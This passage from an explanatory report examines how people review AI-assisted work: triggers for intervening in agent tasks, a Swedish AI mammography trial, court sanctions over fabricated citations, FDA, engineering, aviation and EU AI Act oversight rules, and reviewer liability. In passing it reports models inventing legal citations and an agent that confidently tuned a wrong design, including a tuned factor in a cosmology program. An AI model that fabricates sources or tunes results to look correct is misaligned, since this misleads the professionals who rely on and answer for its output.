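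A long task without step-by-step approval needs a rule for when a person should step in. To apply Nguyen's limit of five to ten sessions without steady improvement, the supervisor needs to choose a measure of progress, such as the largest remaining error, before the work starts. The log alone did not show that Nguyen's agent was stuck, because every entry recorded a new and sensible attempt. Agents also stop by themselves. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but an agent that is confidently tuning the wrong design has no reason to ask.

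The loss from an error also depends on when someone discovers it. If the engineer finds a wrong culvert size before the contractor orders the pipe, she only has to redo the calculation, but once the pipe is under the road, someone has to dig it up. She should therefore review most carefully just before the order. Steps that are hard to undo seem to be uncommon in agents' work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a person could check all of these by reading about one action in 125. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

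How a firm presents work can also affect how closely people check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged more in checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error stood out more. A firm could put the likely consequences of a mistake at the top of each calculation note, next to links to the source of every input.

### A trial that matched review to risk

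A large Swedish trial of breast screening tested whether low-risk cases can safely receive less human review. The trial used a commercial AI system that reads mammograms and gives each a risk score from 1 to 10, not a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening.

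In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Reading workload fell by 44%, about as expected if nearly nine in ten scans had a single reader.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
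|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row is the most important test of lighter review because it counts cancers found after a woman had been cleared. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore can't establish that AI-supported screening prevents such cases, but it rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance.

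Radiologists in the AI group also had the system's help with detection, so the trial doesn't show what sorting the scans would have achieved alone. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't support skipping human review altogether.

An engineering firm could copy the design by giving routine culverts one reviewer and unusual ones two. It would need a risk score that separates good work from bad. A language model's stated confidence often does this poorly, and the firm's own record of errors for each kind of job would probably be a better basis for the score. The firm would also have to keep checking for errors in work that had passed the lighter review, as the Swedish researchers did for two years after screening.

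## What laws and professional rules require of the human reviewer

Laws and professional rules often require a person to check certain work or take responsibility for it, so a firm can't always choose how much review a task gets. Some of these rules require a reviewer who can find errors, while others require only a signature. Many were written before language models existed and cover a model's output only because they cover everything a professional signs.

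### Lawyers and invented citations

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that she can't leave this judgement to a trusted subordinate or a partner. If she signs a model's draft, she is as responsible for it as she would be for a junior lawyer's draft.

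The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in AI. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has first checked its summaries of a smaller sample against the originals and found them accurate. She must not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgement. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whom to discipline.

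The ABA also accepts that tools designed for legal work may need less checking, but that advice calls for caution. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

The first well-known sanction came in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked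 Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. It has therefore grown by about five decisions a day in 2026. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

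These totals don't show whether lawyers are becoming more or less careful, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and its use is rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the decisions also concern people who represent themselves and have no professional training.

Courts treat lawyers and people who represent themselves differently. Of the 50 latest decisions in the database in early May 2026, 18 concerned lawyers and 28 self-represented litigants. Charlotin recorded monetary penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the lawyers and none for the self-represented litigants, who mostly received warnings.

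In one of the remaining four cases, the database lists both a prosecutor and a trial judge as having used AI. The judge signed an order containing invented citations, although judges are supposed to be a further check on what lawyers submit. The Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

Some penalties are much heavier than a fine:

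- The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over repeated errors and fabricated citations (Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*).
- A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).
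- A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)).
- A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

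Some courts have also written the duty into their rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 amendment that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Anyone with access to a legal database can check that a case exists, but judging whether it supports the argument takes a lawyer. The duty of competence covers both, but poor judgement is far harder to prove than a nonexistent case, so the sanctions are mostly evidence about the errors that are easiest to check.

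### Clinicians and the basis for a recommendation

Whether clinical software counts as a medical device under US law depends partly on whether an expert can review its recommendations. If it is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to provide evidence before selling it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing it. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

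For the fourth criterion, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the maker describe in plain language what information the program needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. A doctor can use this information to consider whether the studies included patients like hers.

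The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from ordinary records can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. For urgent decisions, the agency looks for evidence about the software rather than relying on a doctor to catch its mistakes.

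The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. The fourth criterion is also difficult to apply to language models, because their explanations may not show the real basis for their advice.

These rules do require competence, in that the reader must be a health professional. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device. But the criterion concerns what the software allows a doctor to do, and she may still follow wrong advice, as doctors in the Pakistani trial did. If a patient is harmed, the test under ordinary malpractice law is whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have.

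### Engineers and responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the designs for many public works. She may do so only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work, which the national council of licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires, in its position statement, that an engineer in responsible charge be involved from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who do. Reviewing drawings afterwards, without having been involved in the design, is not enough. She must also be able to answer questions about the work from equally qualified engineers. The NSPE's code of ethics forbids her to sign documents on subjects in which she lacks competence.

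These rules come closest of all to requiring real supervision. An engineer who gave an agent a two-line brief for the culvert and read only the finished note would probably not meet them, even if she read it carefully. She would have a much better case if she had chosen the design standard, approved the plan and decided how to allow for debris. An engineer who can't follow the hydraulics can't properly seal the design, however reliable the agent is.

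The NSPE's ethics board applied these principles to AI in a 2024 case about an engineer who sealed AI-assisted design drawings after a cursory review. The drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers said in a policy statement the same year that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace an engineer's professional judgement. Neither society can revoke a licence, but state boards can, and their rules on sealing apply whether a junior or a program did the drafting.

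Licensing boards have punished engineers for inadequately reviewing other people's work. In 1981, suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from their rods, and the engineers' firm approved the drawings without calculating whether the new connection would hold. The engineers argued that the industry customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Missouri's board revoked two engineers' licences anyway, and the courts upheld the decision.

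### Safety-critical systems

Systems whose failure can kill need more than one engineer's signature. Safety standards require more evidence the worse the consequences of a failure could be. In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C assigns each program a level and lists the objectives its developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
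|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | E | 0 | 0 |

As the stakes rise from level C to level A, the main added requirement is a second person's judgement. The number of objectives rises by only 15%, but the number that need independent checking rises sixfold.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a device that acts only in an emergency, such as a shut-off valve, may fail between one time in ten and one time in 100. At the highest, it may fail between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000. Higher levels also require a more independent assessor, ranging from a separate person to a separate organisation.

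Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. To be 95% confident of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, engineers would have to test for about three billion hours without one, which is some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. So they also need evidence about how people built and checked the system, such as a record linking each line of code to a requirement.

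A model can write code for airborne systems, but using one doesn't reduce the checking by much. Under DO-178C, a team that uses a tool to skip or shorten a required step must either verify the tool's output or formally qualify the tool. Qualifying a general-purpose model would be very hard, because its output varies from run to run and its developer replaces it every few months. In practice, the team has to verify the model's code at least as thoroughly as it would verify a person's.

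### Researchers and authorship

Research journals assign responsibility through authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. Since 2023 it has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, takes the same position. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and carefully review what it produced. Schwartz took full responsibility for the paper he wrote with Claude, but he would have had that duty anyway.

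Excluding models from authorship makes a person answerable for mistakes, but doesn't ensure that the person could have found them. Under the committee's rules, an author doesn't need to master every part of a paper, but should know which co-author is responsible for each part. This works less well with a model. If a biologist relies on an agent for the analysis instead of a statistician, perhaps nobody on the paper understands it, but she is accountable under the rules either way.

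### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on human oversight. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary use of a language model for a culvert calculation would probably fall outside these rules. A July 2026 amendment clarified that AI which only assists users is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

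The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

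The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. But neither article sets a minimum time for review or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, as the same trial suggests for doctors trained in using AI. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the person responsible can recognise a wrong answer, but companies often assume that it proves competent oversight, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

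The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match could be especially harmful in those areas.

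These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them, partly because many of the technical standards are unfinished. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also softened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they must support its development, according to White & Case.

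### Does liability make review careful?

Critics argue that such rules can put the blame on someone who had no real chance of finding the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because blaming them protects the technology and the people who chose it. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies can do harm by making flawed systems look safe to use.

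If a firm required an engineer to sign all ten of the day's calculation notes when she had time to check only four, her signature on the other six would make her liable for them without making them any safer. The firm may even do fewer other checks because it has her signature.

Defenders of liability reply that people read more carefully when they have to answer for mistakes, and some experimental evidence supports them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students in a simulated flying task made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But in an earlier study of 25 professional pilots, telling them that they would be accountable made no difference. The pilots who already felt responsible were the ones who double-checked the automation. A threat of punishment may therefore add little for professionals who already take their duty seriously,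 although the study was too small to settle the question.

Liability can also give a professional grounds to refuse. An engineer who can't lawfully seal a design she didn't direct can cite that rule when a manager presses her to seal it quickly. This only helps if she can refuse without losing her job, which is presumably why the EU requires overseers to have authority as well as competence.

The case for blaming a reviewer depends on the kind of error she missed. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, so she usually has a fair chance to discover that a case doesn't exist, and the threat of a fine gives her a reason to look. A penalty wouldn't help a reviewer who didn't know the theory recognise an error like the tuned factor in Nguyen's cosmology program. Liability makes a missed error more serious for the reviewer and so justifies more hours of review, but it doesn't improve her ability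 to find one.

A recent Delaware case shows that a court can take a reviewer's circumstances into account. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). He could still have refused to file the brief until he had checked it.

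Whoever sets the reviewer's workload can also be held responsible. The ABA's model rules require lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure that everyone in it meets their professional duties, and Formal Opinion 512 applies this to AI. In one of the May 2026 decisions that Charlotin lists, a federal court in Maine struck out a brief containing invented material and ordered training, firm procedures and a certification. Firm procedures and certification can do more to prevent later errors than fining one tired reviewer.
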